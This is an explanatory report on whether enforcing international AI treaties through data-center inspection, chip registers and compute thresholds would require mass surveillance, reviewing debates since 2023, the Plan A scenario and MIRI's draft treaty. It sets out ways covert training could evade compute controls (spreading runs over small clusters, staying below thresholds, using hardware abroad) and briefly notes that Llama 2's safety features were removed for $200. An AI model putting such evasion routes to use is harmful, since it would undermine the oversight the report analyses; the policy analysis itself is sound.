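# Data-center inspection and mass surveillance in the enforcement of AI treaties

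## The dispute and the terms it uses

Proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) generally ask states to ban, cap or license the training of the most powerful AI models. Supporters think these models could do harm too great to repair. Such a treaty needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Critics say the checks could not stop at a handful of laboratories. Software is easy to copy and computers are everywhere, so they argue that a government serious about preventing anyone from building a forbidden model would need a surveillance state that monitors what people do with their computers.

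Defenders answer that enforcement would look more like inspecting a chemical plant or a nuclear site. Companies train frontier models, the most capable of their day, in a few very large facilities on chips from a few makers, and an inspector can count the chips in a building without reading anybody's messages. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". The notes to one treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cite the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency already runs around the clock at nuclear sites. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much hardware a dangerous model needs and whether that amount will stay large enough to find.

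### Training, compute and thresholds

The models in question are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. During training, computers run the model over vast amounts of text or other data and correct the weights a little at a time until the model does its task well. A company can then deploy the model, which means running copies of it for users. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training is the most computation-heavy part of developing a model. In the field, "compute" means both this computing work and the hardware that does it.

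One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI chips are the data-center processors that do this arithmetic, and they cost far more than the chips in laptops or phones. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison, so analysts express a mixed stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task.

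How long a run takes follows from four numbers:

time = total FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization)

Speed is the peak rate of one chip. Utilization is the share of that peak that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it delivers about 4 × 10^14. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, in 12.5 million seconds, or about five months. Sixteen chips, the contents of two ordinary AI servers, would take about 2,500 years.

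| Chips (H100) | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 99 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 19 months | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

The exact utilization matters little here. Sastry and colleagues assume 30%, which would stretch the five months to a little over six. The size of the run matters much more. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP won't fit in a small facility, but a thousand chips can do 10^24 FLOP in a month. A thousand H100s draw somewhere above one megawatt, compared with more than 100 megawatts for the type of data center that trained GPT-4. The numbers in the formula can also change. Newer chips are faster than the H100, better methods reduce the total FLOP needed for a given capability, and slow links between distant sites can lower utilization.

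A threshold is the size of run or cluster above which a rule applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. For clusters with fast internal links in a single data center, it set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues argued that only large companies would ever reach the 10^26 threshold, because renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. If anything, they understated the price, because the inputs they list give about $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4's, which is a fifth of the threshold.

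The same order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained on biological sequence data, because they could be used to design weapons. By the formula, two servers with 16 H100s between them reach that threshold in about six months. A regulator worried about one particular danger can thus reasonably set a threshold this low.

Limits on clusters are easier to check than limits on runs, because an inspector can see a rack of chips but has to infer a training run from records or measurements. The formula relates the size of a cluster to the size of the run it can complete in a given time. Someone with only 16 H100s cannot finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in much less than five years without getting more chips or using the ones they have more efficiently.

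### Why the proposals regulate hardware

Besides compute, AI development needs data, algorithms (the methods computers use to turn data into a trained model) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the easiest of the four to govern because it can be detected and measured, and people can be denied access to it.

A large run is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, the power, cooling and networking to support them, and a place to house it all. Compute is also excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can do this, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, however; Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute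 is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same properties and adds that frontier AI requires compute and that few companies control the supply of compute.

Of the ingredients of AI development, people bear most directly on the surveillance charge. Talent is hard to measure, and Sastry and colleagues hold that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit any attempt to govern it. On this view, controlling chips is an alternative to controlling researchers, and governments enforcing a treaty that could not rely on chips would be under more pressure to monitor what researchers do.

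These advantages fade, however, as the amount of compute shrinks. With $200 and a single chip, researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had made public. Some specialized models, such as those that predict how proteins fold, took less than 10^23 operations to train. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute rules cannot reliably cover hardware on this scale, and they would deliberately exclude small-scale and consumer hardware. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so rules with that exclusion would not affect the devices most people own. They say low-compute dangers will require "other policy approaches", and a critic may fairly ask whether some of those would involve watching people.

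Large data centers might also stop being the right place to look once a treaty existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that large training runs will probably happen in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them, but that cheating under a ban would probably be covert, for instance with training spread across many small sites. The paper therefore favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. So the present concentration of training is better evidence about firms that have no reason to hide than about firms or states that do.

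### Telling inspection from surveillance

Targeted inspection is the checking of identified facilities or firms for a defined activity, under stated limits on access and on the use of what the inspectors find. Mass surveillance is the collection of information on people in general, without prior suspicion of the individuals it covers. Courts have their own tests for separating the two. For a treaty proposal, it helps to ask:

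- Whom does it watch?
- What triggers a check?
- What do the inspectors collect?
- What else could the data serve?
- Can the scope grow?

A plain data-center visit is clearly an inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which international inspectors visit the site, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that nobody removes the chips. The inspectors don't have to suspect the owner of anything, but that alone does not make the visit mass surveillance. Routine factory inspections don't require suspicion either, and they apply only to operators of a regulated kind of plant, not to the public.

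Checks on customers are harder to classify as either inspection or mass surveillance. A "know your customer" rule would require companies that rent out compute to identify their customers. If the rule covers only direct buyers of very large amounts, Sastry and colleagues expect almost no privacy burden on consumers, which seems right. The UN Scientific Advisory Board supports compute verification by citing airlines' checks of passenger lists and banks' identity checks against money laundering. Those precedents are unlikely to reassure critics, because they cover every traveler and account holder, nearly all of them under no suspicion. A rule that applies only at the scale of a 10^26-operation training run would stop being targeted if it were extended to everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon.

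Inspectors can collect very different kinds of information from the same data center. A tamper-detecting power meter records how much energy the chips use but not the content of the computation. Sastry and colleagues envisage hardware that would give a regulator a single bit of information, compliant or not. An inspector might also ask to see the workloads, which in a data center that serves a chatbot include users' conversations. How much inspectors need to see therefore depends heavily on whether the less revealing instruments work, and some of them do not exist yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

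Data that inspectors gather for one purpose may serve another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to find hidden data centers, but these images also show whatever else is in the frame. Governments have a similar worry that even the location or capacity of a cluster could reveal strategic secrets, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the transparency-security tradeoff. The usual remedy is legal. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting, by statute where possible, what information regulators may request and from which entities.

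The hardest problem for the defenders is probably that a treaty's scope may grow after it is signed. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to bring risky capabilities within reach of "ungovernable" compute over time. Training on many linked gaming chips was not feasible when they wrote, but they see no fundamental reason it could not become so. A treaty could set a moving limit that covers only the largest training runs of the day, so that inspectors keep visiting large facilities and accept that older capabilities spread. If it instead permanently barred a set level of capability, enforcers would have to follow that capability onto smaller and smaller hardware. The critics' fear applies much more to this fixed limit than to the moving one.

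### The situation in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force limits the training of AI models, and treaty inspection of data centers has only been proposed. The closest U.S. equivalent is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to monitor their models during training and use, let an internal team and an outside auditor test those controls, and have a board committee follow up on the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. The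 auditors would examine a company's safeguards rather than count its chips.

At their September summit, US President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Neither report mentions any discussion of limits on training. Three days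 before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Few observers expect an AI treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in his remarks in Shenzhen. Opinion in the United States is less settled. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. But he notes that the president can veto any bill, and he mentions a treaty with China only as something Washington might one day want.

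## How critics and defenders have argued since 2023

### The exchange of June 2023

Critics' charge of mass surveillance took its present form in 2023, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies keep building it. In Time magazine that year, he called for a cap on computing power and said governments should track sales of AI chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* (2023) reports that he also wanted states to be ready to bomb data centers that broke the rules.

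In June Yudkowsky asked for a stricter rule, under which all advanced AI chips would have to sit in registered data centers. To enforce a ban on large private clusters, officials must find out how many chips each owner has and how they are connected. Under Yudkowsky's rule, any AI chip outside a registered site would be a violation by itself. That rule is simpler, but it would also apply to a university laboratory or a hobbyist with a single chip.

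Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected on Twitter. Judging from a reply by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Narayanan pictured enforcers chasing gamers who meet on the chat service Discord or bring their computers together for a LAN party, and he may have compared limits on chips with attempts to control encryption. Mowshowitz replied under a heading that denied anyone was proposing a global surveillance state. He wrote that a LAN party able to train a frontier model would need an absurd amount of hardware in one place for a long time, and that encryption was a different case because it is software, while chips are physical objects.

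Mowshowitz mainly argued that ordinary law would be enough. He said that advanced chips are the hardest things in the world to manufacture, that their supply chain has several bottlenecks, and that governments already regulate trade in most other goods. Officials who suspected an illegal cluster would have time to apply for a search warrant, because training a frontier model takes more than a few hours. He thought Yudkowsky's rule might even require less surveillance than a looser one.

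The warrant argument is sound but incomplete, because officials need some way to find grounds for suspicion before they can get a warrant. Mowshowitz suggested tracking chips with the technology that already lets governments locate most smartphones, perhaps set up to reveal a location only when too many chips gathered in one place. Phone tracking is an awkward precedent for a defender to choose, because critics of surveillance object to it.

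He also conceded that the compute needed for a dangerous system might fall, and ordinary computers become more powerful, until governments had to either limit ordinary computers or accept that anybody could build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). This concession has shaped the dispute ever since. He thought this might happen decades later, or never, and that governments should make the choice then, when they would know more.

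A reader on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, thought all this was too casual and quoted an AI policy specialist who saw no plausible world after AGI without "global surveillance or globally centralized power". The specialist was describing a predicament, not advocating such a world, but the remark shows that the critics had not invented the idea.

Mowshowitz had also relied on a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for detecting large training runs while preserving other users' privacy. The reader pointed out that Shavit had offered only a high-level design with a set of open problems, and had warned that it might have to guarantee less if nobody solved them. The reader also argued that monitoring data centers would fail once developers learned to train models over the internet, and that the proposals would then "simply become more invasive". Even if a system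 that protected privacy existed, the reader doubted that a government would choose it, and said people would have to live with whatever officials actually installed. Finally, the reader worried that a government able to decide which AI systems may exist would control what could become the most important resource on earth.

Experiments can test the prediction about internet training. The prediction about governments is harder to settle. Mowshowitz's legal argument doesn't really address it, because the reader asked what a state would do and he described what a state could limit itself to.

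### Barnett and Belrose on a lasting pause

Later in 2023, Matthew Barnett made a fuller argument for the critics' side in an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He worried about what it would take to sustain such a ban.

Using Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, Barnett argued that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time. A thousand H100s can perform that much computation in a month. He noted that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even an international ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might lose its effect in a decade. Better algorithms would further reduce the computation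 needed, and he thought they came mostly from small experiments and published papers. He wrote that stopping this kind of progress would probably require an unprecedented monitoring apparatus and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. He therefore thought that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

Barnett called his conclusion uncertain, and he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. His figure of 10^24 FLOP is a guess about what good enough methods could eventually achieve, and he gave no date for it. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much and was not a human-level AI. The argument therefore has little force against a treaty meant to last five years, but a great deal against a permanent fixed limit. A moving limit would avoid most of the policing, but people who think human-level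 AI is itself dangerous will find it hard to accept.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher in the same debate, opposed a pause for two reasons. She doubted that governments would ever agree to a global one, and she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny unacceptably. She relied mostly on Barnett for the second argument.

Her own essay was about the incomplete pause she considered more likely. If governments restricted training but let chip development continue, and chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She expected enforcement to get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller, and illegal laboratories to operate inside the countries that had paused while using hardware in countries that had not. This kind of evasion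 needs no scientific advance, because even a huge, conspicuous data center can be used if inspectors have no right to enter it.

### The quarrel over Plan A

The argument resumed in July 2026 over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz lists what he considers the top ten criticisms, including that controls on compute amount to an authoritarian dystopia.

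The blogger Scott Alexander replied to that criticism in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspection, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either government could stop the chips from working at any time. Data centers that train AI would have to publish basic facts about their training runs and prove which code they were running.

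Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that their stocks are secure, and most people never notice. He contrasts these rules with the ban on cocaine, whose enforcement brought no-knock raids, street searches and drug-sniffing dogs. He estimates that Plan A would move the AI chip business from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

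The contrast between the two drugs is useful, but it also helps the critics. Xanax comes from licensed factories, whereas cocaine comes from a dispersed illegal trade that police pursue by searching people. Chip rules will resemble the Xanax rules only as long as nobody can do the forbidden training outside the licensed system. The Xanax rules also reach individuals, since, as Alexander mentions, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A register of data-center operators would be much less intrusive than that.

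Alexander adds that much of what people fear has already happened. In January 2026, with few people noticing, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, make sure those customers checked their own customers, and submit chips to a third-party laboratory for testing. However, these rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they cover less trade than Plan A would. His other example shows that at least one company already monitors what its users type. After a shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen of its employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities.

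*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) supposes that everything stays in the big data centers, whereas critics' older objections assumed that dangerous training would escape from them. Plan A would put optical taps on data centers that let governments read the traffic as plain text, and it would stop companies from releasing new advanced models for people to run on their own machines. The plan also projects that nearly the whole economy will come to depend on AI. Having few places to inspect would then help a government that wanted to watch everyone.

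Plan A provides for "zero data retention", under which a company does not store what its users write. According to the critique, the plan limits this protection to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A further 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion would have none. If companies filled all three quotas, the fully protected compute would be a millionth of the total, about the size of a single cluster at the threshold in Biden's executive order. The critique also finds few mechanisms to hold either government to the protection, calls zero retention "completely detachable", and expects governments to drop it.

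One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that it would still work with far more protected use and without the ban on releasing new models. This is a large concession. It suggests that a treaty can check training without exposing most users' conversations, but it also means that the governments in charge would choose whether to keep those conversations private, as the critics had been saying.

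### The argument in five premises

Defenders rarely set out their reasoning in full. To get from the concentration of AI hardware to the conclusion that nobody needs to monitor the public, they need all of the following:

1. Building a dangerous model takes a large amount of compute.
2. Compute on that scale sits in few places.
3. Checking those places is enough to catch violations.
4. This will stay true for as long as the treaty lasts.
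5. Governments will keep to the narrow design.

Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023) makes the usual argument that the most dangerous models are also the easiest to regulate, because they require huge collections of chips in data centers the size of football fields, and only governments and major laboratories can obtain that many chips.

A commenter on *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute rules, denied that most of the danger comes from large data centers and large training runs. The proposal's author replied that individuals probably won't be able to train seriously dangerous models before large companies do, and thought the two disagreed about whether a big gain in algorithmic efficiency remains undiscovered. The reply is reasonable without a treaty, because the large companies' models would give some warning of what smaller groups could soon build. But a treaty that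 held the companies back would remove that warning, and individuals could keep catching up.

The critics' main argument against the claim that large compute sits in few places is still the LessWrong reader's point about training over the internet. Alexander answers that the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used proper AI chips in different locations. Phones and laptops would be far worse. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which not even the Chinese government could enlist in secret.

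Inspectors who visit only the largest buildings would miss training spread over several small clusters of AI chips. A complete register of the chips would still include those clusters, and Yudkowsky's rule would cover them all. Training on consumer devices would evade the register too, but it is technically much harder. The LessWrong reader treated these two kinds of dispersal as one problem and so probably overstated how soon monitoring would have to reach private homes.

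Defenders who say that inspecting facilities is enough often cite controls on uranium. A specialist in AI workloads who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls rejects the comparison. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, have a great many legitimate uses. The specialist spent months looking for a technical method that would identify dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

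How much this matters depends on the rule. An inspector who enforces a limit on the number of chips in a building does not need to know what the chips are computing. But if a treaty lets huge data centers serve customers and forbids them to train new models, inspectors have to tell the two activities apart, which makes the specialist's failed search a serious warning.

Facility checks would also miss the illegal laboratory in Belrose's example, which keeps its hardware abroad. Mowshowitz had admitted in 2023 that enforcement against countries outside the agreement, in extreme cases by force, was the one real break with ordinary regulation. Export controls and diplomatic pressure would at least not require surveillance of the public, but a government that tried to catch the laboratory's staff at home would have to examine payments and network traffic.

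The defenders are weakest on whether computing power will stay concentrated in large data centers, and the more careful ones say so. One supporter of a pause wrote in 2026 that controlling large data centers is no harder "right now" than controlling nuclear material, which does not answer Barnett's argument about later decades. Alexander goes into more detail. If production of consumer hardware looked set to reach about twice its current level, Plan A says governments might have to cap it and let firms trade permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both. Production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, and sooner if AI set off an economic boom.

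Some of Alexander's readers disliked the redesigned chips more than the cap. Training consists mostly of multiplication and addition, which graphics software also needs, so a chip that blocks AI work must either be bad at such arithmetic in general or monitor what its owner is doing. Others answered that AI chips are specialized enough to recognize from their specifications. That is true of an H100 today, but the redesign would be needed only once ordinary chips could train dangerous models. Another reader expected manufacturers to sell the most powerful chip the rule allowed, and regulators to then widen the rule. A chip that reported on its owner would be mass surveillance, while a production cap or a chip that is slow at AI work would restrict everyone without collecting information on anyone.

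Plan A answers Barnett's point about algorithms by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models. It would not police research papers, but it would try to steer progress so that most of it came from larger training runs. This would avoid the censorship Barnett feared, but anyone with undeclared chips could use each published gain in efficiency. The scenario itself describes one possible advance, AI that learns on the job, as "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

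Governments might not keep to the narrow design. Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, argues that Plan A hands the state the structures needed for "deep repression and control", and that its verification is meant to detect countries that break the deal but does little to stop abuse by the countries that run it. The AI Futures Project, which quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), replies that the US government can already see what happens in data centers if it wants to, and that the president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block its sales with export controls. It argues that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only the US government can see now.

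This reply is more convincing about training AI than about using it. Publishing the code that trains an AI does let outsiders check on the powerful, but it doesn't protect a user whose conversations pass through the tap. A legal power to demand access occasionally is also different from equipment that provides it all the time. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued more generally that any plan that shares power has a nearly identical version that concentrates power in the hands of those who carry out the plan, and that they would always have reason to prefer that version. On this argument, China would have no reason to agree to Plan A with privacy protections when it could have Plan A without them.

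The plan's author replied that governments could also turn any of the alternatives to authoritarian ends, and asked whether the critics had a better proposal. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly presents the scenario as a floor that other people's policies should match. This is a fair challenge to anyone who prefers an unregulated race, but it gives no assurance that the narrow design would survive. Inspectors could make abuse harder by installing only instruments that count chips or measure power. A later government that wanted to read the traffic would then have to install new equipment, which people might notice.

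## What treaty drafts would have inspectors do

The instruments a treaty needs depend on what its inspectors have to establish. The published designs described here, none of which comes from a government, differ widely on that. The mildest would have the United States and China notify each other before anyone starts a large training run. Intermediate designs would let outside auditors check whether frontier developers keep to agreed limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most ambitious design, which would halt frontier training, possibly for decades.

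### Advance notice of large runs

In August 2026 War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and foreign policy, published an article describing how a US-Chinese agreement on early warning could work. Each side would declare any training run above a set number of operations on covered chips, and an undeclared run of that size would be a violation. A company could train a model of any size if it declared the run and accepted monitoring.

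Companies would do most of the monitoring. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive specified parts of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. Inspectors would ask to enter a site only if the evidence pointed to a violation. Their entry would be under "managed access", which means on terms that protect unrelated secrets.

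The article warns that this scheme could expose the secrets of states and companies, though it would not require anyone to know who uses a chatbot or who studies AI. To check a training run against the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what the training job consists of. From that, a rival could work out how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and which sites do national-security work. Even simple confirmations of compliance could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if analysts combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. Better AI systems might later extract still more from stored records.

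The author proposes a requirement called filterability: monitors should be technically able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. The author calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. A working filter would also help citizens, since equipment that cannot pass on military secrets probably cannot pass on users' messages either. But it would be aimed at foreign inspectors. Both governments have strong reasons to withhold data from a foreign inspector and much less reason to withhold it from their own officials, since their own laws require the records in the first place.

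This design is the easiest to defend against the charge of mass surveillance, but it also offers the least. It works only if both governments would rather have warning of each other's actions than keep a chance of surprising each other. A country that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to join. For anyone who thinks the next large model is itself the danger, the design would provide only advance notice of that model.

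### Audits of frontier developers

Martin and Kelly's model, which relies on independent audits, belongs to the middle level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sets out the same type of treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

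Such an auditor tests a model, reads internal documents and questions managers. This is far more intrusive for the developer than a chip count, but it doesn't affect the public. The audit treaty doesn't specify how auditors learn which developers have crossed the threshold. They could rely on companies to come forward or on a register of large clusters. With a register, the treaty would need some of the same chip tracking as a halt.

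A treaty would have to add a lot to the voluntary auditing in the White House accord of September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories' controls should address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems in unintended ways. But the accord has no penalties for companies that fall short.

The trigger could be something other than compute. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the US government prepare thresholds for when AI systems that do AI research become severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They are unsure whether slowing down is worth the downsides, and they reject any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. To check whether a company had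 crossed such a threshold, someone would have to examine how it divides its research between staff and AI systems, which an inspector could not determine from the chips. That is about as intrusive as inspection can get, but only a handful of companies would face it.

### The MIRI halt, step by step

MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The paper says that policymakers did not write it, that its numbers are best guesses, and that the political will does not yet exist. It is still the most useful of these documents because it specifies details that the others leave vague.

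The draft begins by banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. It also bans post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP, and counts all training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Under the draft, people could keep running these models but could not change them much.

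A government planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the plan in advance, along with all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could request copies of the model and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be overseen.

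The draft contradicts itself about the middle band, since its notes describe it as "reporting but not approval". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, 30 days without a reply counts as approval, although the inspecting agency can extend the period. The difference is large for small developers. By MIRI's arithmetic, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and a single H100 takes about four months. A university group with two servers might therefore need signatures from an American and a Chinese official before starting a ten-day job.

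Inspections may cover training data as well as hardware, and inspectors who review that data may see information about people who have nothing to do with AI. The notes mention personal, medical and banking data. The draft includes reasonable safeguards. It would require logs of inspectors' access and protections against copying, and it would forbid inspectors to remove data from the site.

The next step would be to require every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

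The paper sets the cluster limit at 16 chips to fit its limits on training runs. It assumes that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they reach half their peak speed. Sixteen chips would then need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. (The earlier estimate of five years assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization.) But they would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training, in about 73 days. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit within three months, and facility inspectors would have no reason to visit. According to the paper, the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would only double the time. Enforcing the post-training rule at this scale would depend on people reporting one another, or on checks of what small owners do with their machines.

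States would then have 120 days to locate their existing clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would give the coalition a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. To transfer chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice, get approval, and let inspectors watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

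Owners would keep their property. Large data centers could keep operating where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move into shared facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. An appendix sets out the search in stages: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. The last stage runs past the 120 days allowed in the treaty text, which suggests doubt that states could find the smallest clusters on time.

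Monitoring of new memory and processor chips would begin at fabrication and continue through packaging, testing and assembly until the chips were installed in a declared facility. A factory that could not be part of this chain of custody would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but not to non-members.

One export clause would bar members from selling any chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology to a non-member without authorization and tracking, whatever the chip's purpose. Phone and laptop processors have used finer technology than that for years, so the clause, read literally, would require permits for much of the ordinary chip trade with non-members. Members could still sell ordinary chips to each other without these restrictions.

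Finally, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. At first this would require continuing physical access, because current chips cannot report their activity securely enough. Inspectors could use cameras, the operator's declarations, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun a declared job to see whether it produces the declared result. They could also make some activities impractical, for example by fitting network cables too slow for training, which needs much faster links between chips than serving users does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

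These measures are meant to distinguish training new models from using existing ones. The authors say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing AI is not doing dangerous work for a user. They write that controls on use "would require more invasive measures". They left such controls out because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research.

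That judgment may already be out of date, because Fist and colleagues now see empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. If permitted models could do the research that the treaty forbids, someone would have to check what users ask them to do. Companies already screen for some requests, such as help with biological weapons, but enforcing a treaty that depended on such screening would mean monitoring the public. Of the ways inspection could lead to surveillance, this one seems the most likely to matter, and it could happen even if every chip stays in a declared facility.

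### Tools for finding clusters

The appendix to the MIRI draft rates each search method by the size of cluster it could help to find. These are the authors' judgments, not test results. The ratings for a government searching its own territory include the following:

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong | Some use | None | None |
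| Power-use monitoring | Some use | None | None | None |
| Physical inspection | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some use |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Some use | Some use |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some use |
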